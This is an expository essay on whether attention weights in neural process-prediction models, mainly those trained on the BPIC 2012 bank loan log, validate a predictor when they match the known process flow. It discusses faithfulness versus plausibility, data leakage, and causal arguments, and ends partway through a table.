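# Checking attention patterns against a known process flow as evidence that a predictor is sound

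## Process prediction, attention weights and what the check compares

Predictive process monitoring means forecasting which step comes next in a running case of routine work, how the case will end and how much longer it will take. The case might be a loan application, an IT support ticket or a hospital stay. Researchers train models on the records of past cases and apply them to cases still under way. Many of these models are neural networks, whose calculations nobody can follow by eye.

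Some of the networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each past event a numerical weight before combining the events into a prediction. The weights are easy to print out. When the largest ones fall on the events that someone familiar with the process would have picked, some researchers accept this agreement as validation that the model has learned the process. Some critics reply that the agreement shows only what people expect to see. Others say that it isn't evidence until someone shows that the weights matter to the prediction, or that only tests of the predictor's behaviour can establish whether it has learned the process.

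### Event logs and the loan process

An event log records past cases, with one row per event. Each event has a case number, an activity name and a time, and usually a code for the resource, meaning the person or system that acted. One log that appears throughout this literature is usually called BPIC 2012. It comes from a Dutch financial institution, and van Dongen (2012) released it in *BPI Challenge 2012* for a competition among process analysts. It covers applications for personal loans and overdrafts from October 2011 to March 2012, with 262,200 events in 13,087 cases. The log is still in use. *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (Spaeh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 13 logs used to test a new predictor at the process-mining company Celonis.

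The rows below come from two cases in an extract from the log printed in *Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (Wickramanayake, He and colleagues, 2021). Some rows in between are omitted here.

| Case | Activity | Time | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173688 | A_SUBMITTED | 1 Oct 2011, 08:38:44 | 112 |
| 173688 | A_PARTLYSUBMITTED | 1 Oct 2011, 08:38:44 | 112 |
| 173688 | A_PREACCEPTED | 1 Oct 2011, 08:39:37 | 112 |
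| 173688 | A_ACCEPTED | 1 Oct 2011, 19:42:43 | 10862 |
| 173694 | W_Calling after sent offers | 27 Oct 2011, 02:50:22 | 11203 |
| 173694 | W_Calling after sent offers | 29 Oct 2011, 20:41:29 | 11181 |
| 173694 | W_Calling after sent offers | 1 Nov 2011, 23:55:35 | 11189 |
| 173694 | O_ACCEPTED | 5 Nov 2011, 01:04:52 | 10609 |
| 173694 | A_APPROVED | 5 Nov 2011, 01:04:52 | 10609 |

The first letter of an activity's name shows whether it concerns the application (A), the offer to the customer (O) or a work item that staff pick up from a queue (W). Wickramanayake and colleagues think resource 112 is probably an automated agent.

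A trace is the sequence of all events in one case, ordered by time. A prefix is the first part of a trace, and a predictor can use only the prefix as input because the rest of the case has not happened yet. Cases with the same sequence of activities belong to the same variant. BPIC 2012 has 4,366 variants, about one for every three cases, and its traces average 20 events and run up to 175. Part of this variety comes from the way events were recorded. Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar noticed in *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process*, the winning entry in the competition, that O_ACCEPTED, A_REGISTERED and A_ACTIVATED appear together with A_APPROVED in random order. When they removed redundant events of this kind, the number of variants fell to 3,346.

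Van Dongen, Ferreira and Weber (2012), who organised the competition, describe how a successful application proceeds in *8th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2012*. A customer applies through a web page, software runs some checks, and staff phone the customer for more information. If the customer is eligible, the bank mails an offer. When the offer comes back, staff assess it, phone again if anything is missing, and then approve and activate the loan.

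Most applications never get that far. Bautista and colleagues count 3,429 that the bank declined immediately. In 7,367 cases the application reached A_PREACCEPTED, meaning that the bank provisionally accepted it but needed more information. The next step is often W_Filling in information for the application. Other cases go to W_Fixing incoming lead, where staff follow up on an incomplete submission. The bank sent an offer (O_SENT) in 5,015 cases, and staff then followed up with the customer under W_Calling after sent offers. The customer replied (O_SENT_BACK) in 3,254 cases, and 2,246 applications ended in A_APPROVED. When the customer did not reply, the offer was usually cancelled. Cancellations jump at day 30, which Bautista and colleagues attribute to a bank policy on inactive cases, so the process depends on elapsed time as well as on activities.

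In next-activity prediction, the predictor receives a prefix $\langle e_1, \dots, e_r \rangle$ of a trace $\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$ and predicts the activity of $e_{r+1}$. The network computes a probability for every activity in the log and predicts the most probable one. A trace of $n$ events yields $n-1$ predictions, which vary widely in difficulty. A_PARTLYSUBMITTED follows A_SUBMITTED in all 13,087 cases, so any competent model gets that step right. That step accounts for about one in twenty of all the predictions the log allows.

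Overall accuracy is therefore a coarse measure, and it also depends on which rows a researcher keeps. Spaeh and colleagues report 86% on BPIC 2012. Wickramanayake and colleagues report 79% and 78% for their two models, but these results are not directly comparable with the 86% because they come from a version with only the completed activities, which has 164,506 events.

### How the weights arise

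Most current models use the form of attention introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The paper also introduced the transformer, a network that relates all positions of a sequence to one another at once. In a process predictor, the network first turns each event of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. It then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors for each event: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position gathering information. The keys determine how much it gathers from each event, and the values are the information it gathers.

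To get the weights for one position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every event (multiply the vectors component by component and add up the results). It divides each product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole thing fits on one line:

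$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it is almost flat and learning stalls.

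This example uses invented numbers and a case that has reached its first follow-up call, with the prefix reduced to three events. The query comes from the last event. The key vectors have four components, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the value vectors have two.

| Event | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_PREACCEPTED | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
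| O_SENT | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| W_Calling after sent offers | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 5) | (0, 1.22) |

The output is (0.76, 1.22). We assume that the rest of the network uses the first number as the score for O_SENT_BACK and the second as the score for another call, and that these are the only possible next events. A second softmax then predicts another call with a probability of about 0.6.

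O_SENT has two thirds of the weight, but all the support for the predicted call comes from the previous call. If O_SENT is removed and its weight is shared between the other two events in proportion, the probability of another call rises to about 0.97, so the most heavily weighted event was lowering that probability. Yu and Ha (2026) make the general point in *Warranted Attention* that a high weight gives the proportion read from an item, not how strongly that item supports a particular prediction.

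Real models run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices, and the network joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer. *Attention Please* (Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) examines a process predictor with one layer of four heads. Spaeh and colleagues built a predictor with four layers of four heads each, in which each event can draw only on itself and earlier events. A prefix of 15 events therefore produces 120 weights per head and 1,920 in all.

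An event has no single attention weight, so anyone who wants one has to choose how to calculate it. Spaeh and colleagues use the final layer's weights in the row for the position making the prediction. Käppel and colleagues, for their own explanation method, sum the weights across all heads and then total each event's column, which measures how much every position in the prefix draws on that event. These are different quantities and may pick out different events. Weights above the first layer are also harder to interpret because the vector at an event's position already contains information from other events.

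Recurrent networks offer a simpler case. A recurrent network works through a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running state. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, used two of them to predict heart failure from patients' past visits. One network produces a single score for each visit, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the individual components of the visit's own vector $v_j$. The prediction depends on the sum

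$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. Wickramanayake and colleagues carried this design over to event logs, with events in place of visits. A prefix of ten events then has exactly ten event weights, and no one needs to choose among heads. But Choi and colleagues are careful about what those weights tell a reader: $\alpha$ alone shows which visit was influential and leaves open why.

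### What the check compares

A researcher who wants to compare attention weights with the known process usually starts from a decision point, an activity after which the case can go several ways, such as A_PREACCEPTED, or W_Calling after offers have been sent. A_SUBMITTED would be uninformative because only one step can follow it. The researcher lists the past events that the process marks as relevant to the next step, finds the events with the heaviest weights, either for a single case or averaged over many, and checks whether the two agree. From here on, "match" means this agreement.

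In the worked example, the check succeeds even though O_SENT made the predicted activity less likely. O_SENT has the largest weight, and it belongs on the list because a follow-up call makes sense only if the bank has sent an offer.

The attention weights may be compared with a documented procedure, set down in a model, a manual or an expert report, or with a process map, which is a diagram of which activities followed which, drawn by software from the log itself. Alternatively, an expert may judge the weights directly. Wickramanayake and colleagues used published expert reports on the loan process together with maps from a program called Disco. A map depends on its settings. Bautista and colleagues got their clean path from submission to approval by keeping only approved cases and setting the program's thresholds for activities and paths to the strictest level.

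The standard is often looser than these. Spaeh and colleagues show the attention weights for one 15-event prefix of BPIC 2012 and remark that the predicting position attends to earlier "semantically relevant" events, such as two steps in which the bank finalised the application. They judged relevance themselves, without listing the relevant events beforehand.

### Plausible, faithful, sound

An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, which in practice means that it fits what they know or expect. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart because an explanation can have either property without the other. A match between the attention weights and the known process seems to be evidence of plausibility, because the check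 compares the weights with what people know about the process and does not test what the weights do inside the network.

Soundness is a property of the predictor, whereas plausibility and faithfulness are properties of an explanation. A sound predictor bases its predictions on regularities of the process that hold in new cases. A predictor could score well on the loan log without being sound. The log has so many variants for so few cases that a large network could memorise whole sequences. A model could also use leaked information. The log records O_CANCELLED at the same moment as A_CANCELLED, so a model that forecasts a case's outcome with O_CANCELLED in its input already has the answer. Or a model could rely on a coincidental correlation. If resource code 112, which stands for the bank's software, happens to go with one kind of next step, a model can predict that step from the code, but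 it will fail once the bank gives the software a new number.

Process theorists also call a workflow diagram sound when every case can always still finish, nothing is left pending when it does, and every step can occur in some case, as *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* (2020) sets out. Here the word describes a predictor and does not have that technical meaning.

### An inference in two steps

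"The weights match the process, so the predictor is sound" packs two inferences into one sentence, and they need different evidence.

The first inference goes from "the weights match" to "the model relies on those events", which is a claim about faithfulness. A model relies on an event if changing or removing that event would change the prediction in the way the explanation implies. The inference fails in the three-event example because the weight is on O_SENT but the prediction comes from somewhere else. To find out whether it also fails for a real model, someone has to change the model's inputs or weights and observe the effect on the output.

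The second step infers from the model's reliance on those events that the predictor is sound. Suppose interventions confirm that a prediction of O_SENT_BACK depends on the O_SENT event. An event in a log has several attributes, so the prediction might depend only on the code of the employee who sent the offer. It might also depend on a memorised sequence that happens to include O_SENT. The weight on the event as a whole is the same in each case. Distinguishing these cases requires data for which the process regularity and its substitute would lead to different predictions, such as offers from employees absent from the training log or event orders that did not occur in it.

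## The case for treating a match as validation

Some researchers argue that when attention weights match the known process, no experiment is needed to show that the model relies on the inputs with high weights. The network multiplies its inputs by these weights to make a prediction, so they think an explanation built from the weights must describe the model accurately. They then need to check only whether the explanation makes sense, which people who know the process can judge. Wickramanayake and colleagues state this view most plainly. They say each explanation "will be true to the model" because it comes from inside the model, and they go straight to comparing the explanations with knowledge of the process.

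Tools such as LIME and SHAP explain a network from outside. LIME, for instance, varies the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. The explanation describes the formula, so someone still has to show that the formula behaves like the network. Reading the attention weights from the network itself seems to avoid that problem.

### The medical model behind the approach

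The design goes back to RETAIN, the heart-failure model. Choi and colleagues built it because ordinary attention in a recurrent network is hard to interpret. The weights there apply to the network's hidden states, and the state for one visit already mixes in information from other visits. RETAIN keeps the visits apart. A single matrix turns the codes of one visit (diagnoses, drugs, procedures) into that visit's vector, and the recurrent networks only produce the weights. The score for heart failure is then a plain sum, and the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$ is

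$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code appears in that visit, $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the vector the model learned for the code, and $W$ belongs to the final layer. The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score.

This clarity did not make RETAIN less accurate. Choi and colleagues compared 3,884 patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not. They measured each model's AUROC, which is how often it ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above a random patient who did not. RETAIN and a conventional recurrent network both reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

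To check whether the contributions made sense, they picked one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then several heart conditions, then heart failure. The skin codes contributed little, "as expected", and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. They also reversed the order of the patient's visits, which lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. Adding two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered it to 21.7%. One patient is limited evidence, but changing the record shows directly that order and medication affect the output.

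Sindhgatta, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Interpretable Predictive Models for Business Processes*, applied attention of this kind to event logs and concluded that it offers "a sound approach to generate meaningful interpretations". Three of them then worked with Wickramanayake on the later paper, which uses the 2020 network as a baseline. That paper keeps RETAIN's architecture and the comparison with expectations, but it reports no experiment like the one with the reversed record.

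### The shared and the specialised model

Wickramanayake and colleagues compare two networks, which they call shared and specialised. Both receive three attributes of each event: the activity, the resource code and the time since the case began. Both compute an event attention $\alpha_i$, one weight per event, and an attribute attention $\beta_i$, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that scale the components of the event's vector. They produce these weights with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, which here read the prefix forwards and backwards.

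The shared model joins the three attributes into one vector $v_i$ and passes it to two LSTMs, one for $\alpha$ and one for $\beta$. It then scales each event vector by its $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, as in RETAIN, and adds the results to get the context vector $c$. A final layer turns $c$ into a probability for each possible next activity. The specialised model has a separate LSTM for each attribute, so the attention on activities depends on activities alone. It scales each attribute by its own $\beta$, joins the results and then computes $\alpha$ with a fourth LSTM. The final sum has the same form.

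The two models also encode activities and resource codes differently. The specialised model uses one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the place reserved for the activity or code and zeros elsewhere, so the product $\alpha_i\beta_i$ at that place is the weight on, say, O_SENT in the seventh event. The shared model uses a learned embedding, which spreads each activity over many components. Wickramanayake and colleagues still take an activity's weight from the component whose position equals the activity's code number, although a learned embedding does not tie component 5 to activity 5. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by including the embedding in their formula. Some of the differences between the two models' explanations may therefore come from how the shared model's weights were read.

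In accuracy the models are nearly equal:

| Log | Shared | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012, completed activities | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BPIC 2012, application events only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BPIC 2012, offer events only | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BPIC 2012, completed work items only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| BPIC 2017 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

BPIC 2017 is a later log from the same bank. On the first log in the table, earlier models scored between 63% and 80%. Both networks beat the best earlier result on work items by about seven points. Wickramanayake and colleagues attribute this gain to the use of elapsed time.

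These predictors do well on this test, but their accuracies are weak evidence about new cases because Wickramanayake and colleagues shuffled prefixes, not whole cases, before setting 30% aside for testing. The first six events of a case can end up in the test set while the first seven, which include the answer, are in the training set. A network that had memorised sequences would therefore also do well.

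### Two decision points in the loan process

Wickramanayake and colleagues explained predictions at two points where a loan application can go several ways. For each predicted activity, they gave a global explanation, which covers that prediction in general, and local explanations for single cases. They compared these explanations with process maps and with the report by Bautista and colleagues.

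The first decision point is A_PREACCEPTED. The map shows the bank accepting, cancelling or declining the application, filling in missing information, or fixing the incoming lead. Both models predict only the last two. When they predict W_Filling in information for the application, the attention weight is concentrated on resource 112 in the last event, and the predicted probability never exceeds 0.55. When they predict W_Fixing incoming lead, the weight is on elapsed time, and they identify these cases without error.

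Wickramanayake and colleagues find this reasonable. This early in a case, the activities are almost identical across applications and give the model little information. Every case that does not continue to W_Fixing incoming lead has resource 112 at this point, while the cases that do continue to it have many different resources. Given code 112, the model makes a weak guess at the most common continuation.

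This is useful to know about the model, but the match is with a statistical pattern in the log. In the published descriptions of the procedure, the next step doesn't depend on an account number. An expert might reasonably object to the weight on 112, or accept it because the code marks automatic handling. The comparison has no rule for deciding between these reactions.

The weight on elapsed time is hard to interpret. According to Wickramanayake and colleagues, any resource other than 112 at this point identifies a case that needs its lead fixed. The perfect score could therefore come from the absence of code 112, and the weights could not show this, because a one-hot vector carries weight only for the code that is present. Elapsed time may also contain much of the same information. In case 173688 the software reached A_PREACCEPTED 53 seconds after submission, and staff presumably take longer.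 To separate these possibilities, someone could replace a staff member's code with 112, leave the times unchanged and see whether the prediction changes.

At the second decision point, the bank has sent an offer and is calling the customer. When predicting O_SENT_BACK, the customer's reply, the shared model puts the most weight on the last three calls. The specialised model puts the most weight on the most recent O_SENT, and some on the calls and elapsed time. A customer can return only an offer that the bank has sent, and Wickramanayake and colleagues judge that the specialised model's explanation "makes more sense as per the actual process flow".

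The study also used both models to predict whether the offer would be cancelled or declined. Both put high weight on elapsed time and on repeated calls shortly before the decision point. This fits the explanation that the bank gives up after several unanswered calls, and it fits the jump in cancellations at day 30 that Bautista and colleagues found. This match is the most persuasive in the study because the expected pattern is specific and has support outside the model, and because elapsed time could separate customers who will reply from those who won't.

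The O_SENT example is weaker. If the bank makes these calls only after sending an offer, every prefix at this point contains O_SENT, so its presence does not help predict the outcome. Any useful information would have to come from something else, such as how long ago the bank sent the offer or how many calls it has made since, and the shared model's weights on the last three calls could reflect that too. In BPIC 2017, where the decision point is O_Returned, the shared model gives O_Returned itself the highest weight for one of the possible next steps. Wickramanayake and colleagues question whether a label common to every prefix is a valid basis for that prediction, but they do not raise the same doubt about O_SENT, in the example they count in the specialised model's favour.

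### Are the weights faithful by construction?

The argument from construction is strongest for networks of this type. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known, anyone can calculate exactly how much each event added to each score. Unlike in a transformer with several layers, no earlier layer has mixed the events together.

But the weights themselves depend on the input. LSTMs compute them from the prefix, so changing one event can change the weights on all the others. Choi and colleagues are explicit about this in deriving their formula: they hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed while they vary the input. When the model actually runs, nothing holds them fixed. If $x_k$ is some input belonging to event $k$, the product rule gives its full effect on the context vector:

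$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_k} = \alpha_k \, \beta_k \odot \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x_k} \; + \; \sum_j \frac{\partial (\alpha_j \beta_j)}{\partial x_k} \odot v_j$$

The first term is the direct contribution, which an explanation based on the weights can capture. The sum after it is the effect of $x_k$ on the weights of every event in the prefix. The explanation omits this effect, and nothing in the architecture keeps it small.

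In an invented example, a model built like the shared one receives a prefix with two events, O_SENT and a follow-up call. O_SENT adds three times its weight to the score for O_SENT_BACK, and the call adds three times its weight to the score for another call. The resource codes add nothing, because their attribute attention is zero. However, the LSTM that computes event attention gives O_SENT a weight of 0.9 if employee A sent the offer and 0.1 if employee B did. If these are the only two possible next steps, the model predicts O_SENT_BACK with a probability of 0.92 for employee A and 0.08 for employee B. The employee's code therefore decides the prediction, but the explanation for employee A puts 90% of the event weight on O_SENT and gives the code no weight. An expert would probably approve of that explanation.

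The specialised model is better protected against this. It scales the resource codes by their attribute attention before passing them to the event attention, so a code with an attribute attention of exactly zero cannot affect the event weights. A code with an attribute attention close to zero can still affect them, since the LSTM may amplify the scaled value.

There is also a gap between the direct contribution and the numbers that Wickramanayake and colleagues report. They use the product $\alpha\beta$, whereas the contribution in RETAIN also includes the final layer and the value of the input. Both omissions matter:

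- **The final layer.** Wickramanayake and colleagues let $\beta$ take negative values so that its sign would show whether a feature counts for or against a decision. But the final layer has separate coefficients for each next activity. The same positive weight can raise the score for O_SENT_BACK and lower the score for another call.
- **The value of the input.** An activity enters the specialised model as a 1, while elapsed time enters as a number whose size depends on the unit. All else being equal, a model that measures time in hours needs a weight 24 times smaller than one that measures it in days to get the same contribution. A high weight on elapsed time, as in the predictions of W_Fixing incoming lead, is therefore not directly comparable with a weight on a resource code.

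Using the full contribution formula would fix both problems, but it would still omit an input's effect on the weights. A prediction relies on an event if it would have changed without that event, and this has to be measured because even a perfect decomposition cannot establish it.

### Right and wrong predictions, better and worse models

In the following examples, explanations look no worse when the model is wrong, although one might hope they would if a match validates a model. Wickramanayake and colleagues show a correct and an incorrect prediction of *W_Filling in information for the application*, and in both the weight is on resource 112. They do the same for *O_SENT_BACK*, and in both the specialised model's weight is on the last *O_SENT*. In BPIC 2017, the models rarely recognise cases about to reach *O_Accepted*. For two such cases, the explanations "closely mimic" the usual explanations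 for the activities the model wrongly predicted.

A defender of the view can accept all of this. A faithful explanation of a mistake should show what led to it, and evidence can be a good reason for a prediction that turns out wrong. On this view, a match supports the model's general way of predicting, not the correctness of any particular prediction. The reply is fair, but it limits what a match can be used for. An employee deciding on one loan application sees one explanation. If it is a misleading explanation, meaning a plausible one for a wrong prediction, the employee can't tell from the explanation that the prediction is wrong.

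The match was not much more useful for choosing between the two models. In their September 2021 preprint, Wickramanayake and colleagues reached "no definite conclusion that one approach is better than the other". Their revised version of April 2022 keeps the two decision points and the BPIC 2012 accuracies and adds the BPIC 2017 examples. There they conclude that the specialised model "often gives better interpretations", and in the abstract of the journal version they write that it tends to give more relevant ones. They still do not name an overall winner. The change of emphasis may be justified, but neither version gives a method for scoring explanations, so the evidence could have supported either verdict.

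### How the practice continues

The same reasoning is still in use, though the logs and architectures have changed since then. In *Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, Wang and Damiani (2025) represent each case as a graph, a chain of events linked by arrows. Some versions of their model multiply the attention score of event $i$ by $e^{-\lambda\delta_i}$, where $\delta_i$ is the time from that event to the end of the case, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly older events lose influence.

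Wang and Damiani plotted the attention weights for a log of 7,554 IT incidents. The weight was concentrated on the last five to ten events, or on the last two or three in cases of more than 55 events. They call the plots "strong evidence" that the model adapts its attention to events that are both relevant and recent. The weights match the general expectation that recent events matter most, and the known process plays little part in the comparison.

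Some of that recency comes from the formula. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the value Wang and Damiani chose for this log, the time factor reduces the oldest event's score by about a quarter. That is too little to explain such a sharp concentration on the last few events, so the plots may well show something the network learned. But it may not help prediction. In the versions without the time factor, they note, each event has only one neighbour and its normalised attention weight is always 1, so attention cannot favour one neighbour over another. Those versions were more accurate on four of the five logs. On a helpdesk log they reached 96%, against 75% with the time factor. The time factor helped only on the incident log shown in the plots, by at most 1.4 percentage points.

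Wang and Damiani also report a correlation of 0.74 between the attention weights and their model's scores for types of transition between events, which they take as a sign that the model makes meaningful use of transitions. But the model adds the transition score when it calculates the attention weight, so some correlation follows from the arithmetic. A more basic worry is that $\delta_i$, as they define it, runs to the last event of the complete case, and the time of that event is unknown while the case is under way. This possible leak of future information is not visible in the plots.

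*Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to project planning. Its model gives an average weight of 0.38 to an activity's immediate predecessors, 0.29 to activities that share its resources, 0.18 to its successors and 0.15 to the activity itself. A project planner would expect this order, since delays in earlier activities hold up later ones. The paper concludes that the weight on shared resources "validates" the decision to include resource links in the graph. A more direct test would be to remove those links and see whether the predictions get worse.

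*Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network* (2026) compares attention with the transitions that a process graph allows. Spaeh and colleagues report that their model tends to give more attention to attributes that carry more information about the next activity.

### When several models agree

A related argument is that if networks and simpler methods all pick out the same events, the result is less likely to be a quirk of attention. Velioglu, Göpfert and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Improved Modeling of Processes*, trained logistic regression, a decision tree and a transformer to sort completed cases into two classes. For BPIC 2017, a case was undesirable if A_Incomplete occurred in it and desirable otherwise.

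In the logistic regression, A_Validating contributed most towards the undesirable class and O_Refused most towards the desirable one. The same two events ranked highest in the decision tree. For the transformer, Velioglu and colleagues show one case in which most of the attention goes to A_Validating, and averages that overlap with the other models' results. They conclude that "all models agree on the most relevant features".

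This is better support than a transformer's weights could provide alone. Logistic regression has coefficients that show directly how each input affects the score. For the decision tree, Velioglu and colleagues also shuffled each feature across the test cases and measured how much performance fell, which is an intervention. It is reasonable to trust attention somewhat more when it picks out the same events as these methods. By the same logic, disagreement should count against at least one of the explanations. The shared and specialised models disagree about the follow-up calls, and their accuracy is too similar to show which explanation to doubt.

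Agreement between models also doesn't protect against a flaw in the data, because all the models learn from the same log. When Velioglu and colleagues left the event A_Incomplete in the input, it leaked the outcome. All three types of model agreed because they used this leak, and each reached an AUROC of 0.998 or higher on the test cases.

Velioglu and colleagues then removed A_Incomplete, but traces of it may have survived. Deleting an event from a sequence makes its neighbours adjacent, and the resulting pair may be rare in cases where the event never occurred. Logistic regression scored 0.81 when its input recorded only which events occurred, and 0.98 when it recorded pairs of consecutive events. Order may matter in this process, but pairs created by the deletion would produce the same increase. A_Validating could be prominent for a similar reason if the bank validates an application again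 after the customer completes it. O_Refused points towards the "desirable" class, which here means only that A_Incomplete never occurred, so a case with a refused offer can still belong to it.

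## The case that a match shows only what people expect

The experts who approve a set of attention weights know the loan process, but they don't know what the network computed. Critics conclude that their approval shows only that the weights fit the experts' picture of the process. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue for this view at length ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). They want researchers to stop using plausibility to evaluate explanations or to choose between methods of producing them. They define it as a similarity score:

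$$P = \text{similarity}(E^{\text{human}}, E^{\text{AI}})$$

$E^{\text{AI}}$ is the explanation that comes with the model's prediction, and $E^{\text{human}}$ is the one a person would give from prior knowledge. For a loan application, $E^{\text{AI}}$ would be the attention weights and $E^{\text{human}}$ would be a list of past events that matter for the next step. A match between the two is therefore a high value of $P$.

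Researchers compute the similarity in several ways. The pointing game counts how often the feature with the most weight lies in the area that people marked. Intersection over union divides the number of features that both explanations pick by the number that at least one of them picks. Suppose an expert marks O_SENT and the last call as relevant, while the network gives the most weight to O_SENT and the second most to A_PREACCEPTED. This counts as a hit in the pointing game, and the intersection over union is one third. Neither measure takes the prediction into account, so the weights behind a wrong prediction can score as high as those behind a right one.

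Evidence of this kind is also common outside process prediction. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable, while 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively and 22% ran a user study. According to Jin and colleagues, 62 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, the most popular of the review's twelve criteria.

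Nauta and colleagues also found papers that skipped quantitative evaluation on the grounds that their architecture was interpretable by design. Wickramanayake and colleagues use similar reasoning.

### How an explanation can convince without being accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg reject that reasoning. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified, and cite attention as an example because several groups had already cast doubt on its faithfulness in language models.

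To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they describe a system with a second component that writes a short explanation of each decision. Its developers train this component on explanations written by people. The output sounds right because it imitates people, and nothing in the training ties it to the calculations behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly calls the explanations that language models give of their own answers highly plausible and questionably faithful.

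Nobody trains the attention weights in these process predictors to imitate an expert, so they can't mislead in quite this way, but they can still mislead. In the earlier example with employees A and B, the weight on O_SENT looked convincing although the employee's code determined the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. An expert's rating therefore measures plausibility, whatever the researcher asked. They also object to comparing explanations with human answers, because this brings in beliefs about what the model should do. A good explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too, where the model did something different from what it should have done.

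### The causal argument

Jin and colleagues base a claim about evidence on this distinction. In their diagram, arrows run from each quantity to whatever depends on it. The model and the explanation method produce the explanation. The plausibility score depends on this explanation and the human one, and the faithfulness score depends on this explanation and the model.

In this diagram the two scores can be correlated overall because the explanation feeds into both. But a researcher with the weights already printed out is in a different position. The explanation is now fixed, and the plausibility score can vary only with the human explanation, which no arrow connects to the model. Learning the score $P$ therefore adds nothing about the faithfulness score $F$:

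$$\Pr(F \mid E^{\text{AI}}, P) = \Pr(F \mid E^{\text{AI}})$$

If this is right, someone who has seen the attention weights learns nothing more about how the network works from an expert's approval of them.

The conclusion follows from the diagram, but the diagram omits a connection that matters in process prediction. The bank's process generated the log that trained the network, and the expert knows that process. If we add arrows from the process to the human explanation and to the model, the two have a common cause, and fixing the attention weights doesn't remove the connection between them. The expert's approval can then be evidence about the model. An outsider who sees a heavy weight on O_SENT can't tell whether the network has learned a rule of the process or a coincidence in the log, but an expert can at least confirm that such a rule exists.

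In an appendix, Jin and colleagues consider a related objection, that human knowledge is a legitimate standard for explanations because it helped to shape the model. They reply that a model never fully represents its training data or the knowledge behind it, so discrepancies will always remain. This is a good reason not to treat an expert's explanation as the correct answer, but it doesn't justify giving the expert's approval no weight, because an imperfect connection between the model and human knowledge can still provide evidence.

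### Two unknowns and one observation

It is hard to say how much evidence a match provides, because that depends on whether the weights are faithful and whether the predictor is sound, and nobody has established either. Nauta and colleagues raise a version of this problem, taken from Gilpin and colleagues, in which an explanation that looks unreasonable may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Inspecting the explanation can't reveal which. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, repeats the warning.

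The same difficulty arises when the explanation looks reasonable. A match would support the model if earlier tests had shown that the attention weights were faithful, because the network would then be relying on the events that the process marks as relevant. If the tests had instead shown that the predictor was sound, a match would support using attention as an explanation. Without either result, a match can't establish both that the weights are faithful and that the predictor is sound.

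An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a match provides in that situation. Suppose a predictor is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and its weights are equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful. Faithful weights match the process 90% of the time if the predictor is sound and 10% of the time if it isn't. Unfaithful weights match 90% of the time in either case, perhaps because the network tends to put weight on recent events and experts tend to think recent events matter.

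| Predictor | Weights | Chance of a match | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | 90% | 32% |
| Unsound | Faithful | 10% | 4% |
| Sound | Unfaithful | 90% | 32% |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | 90% | 32% |

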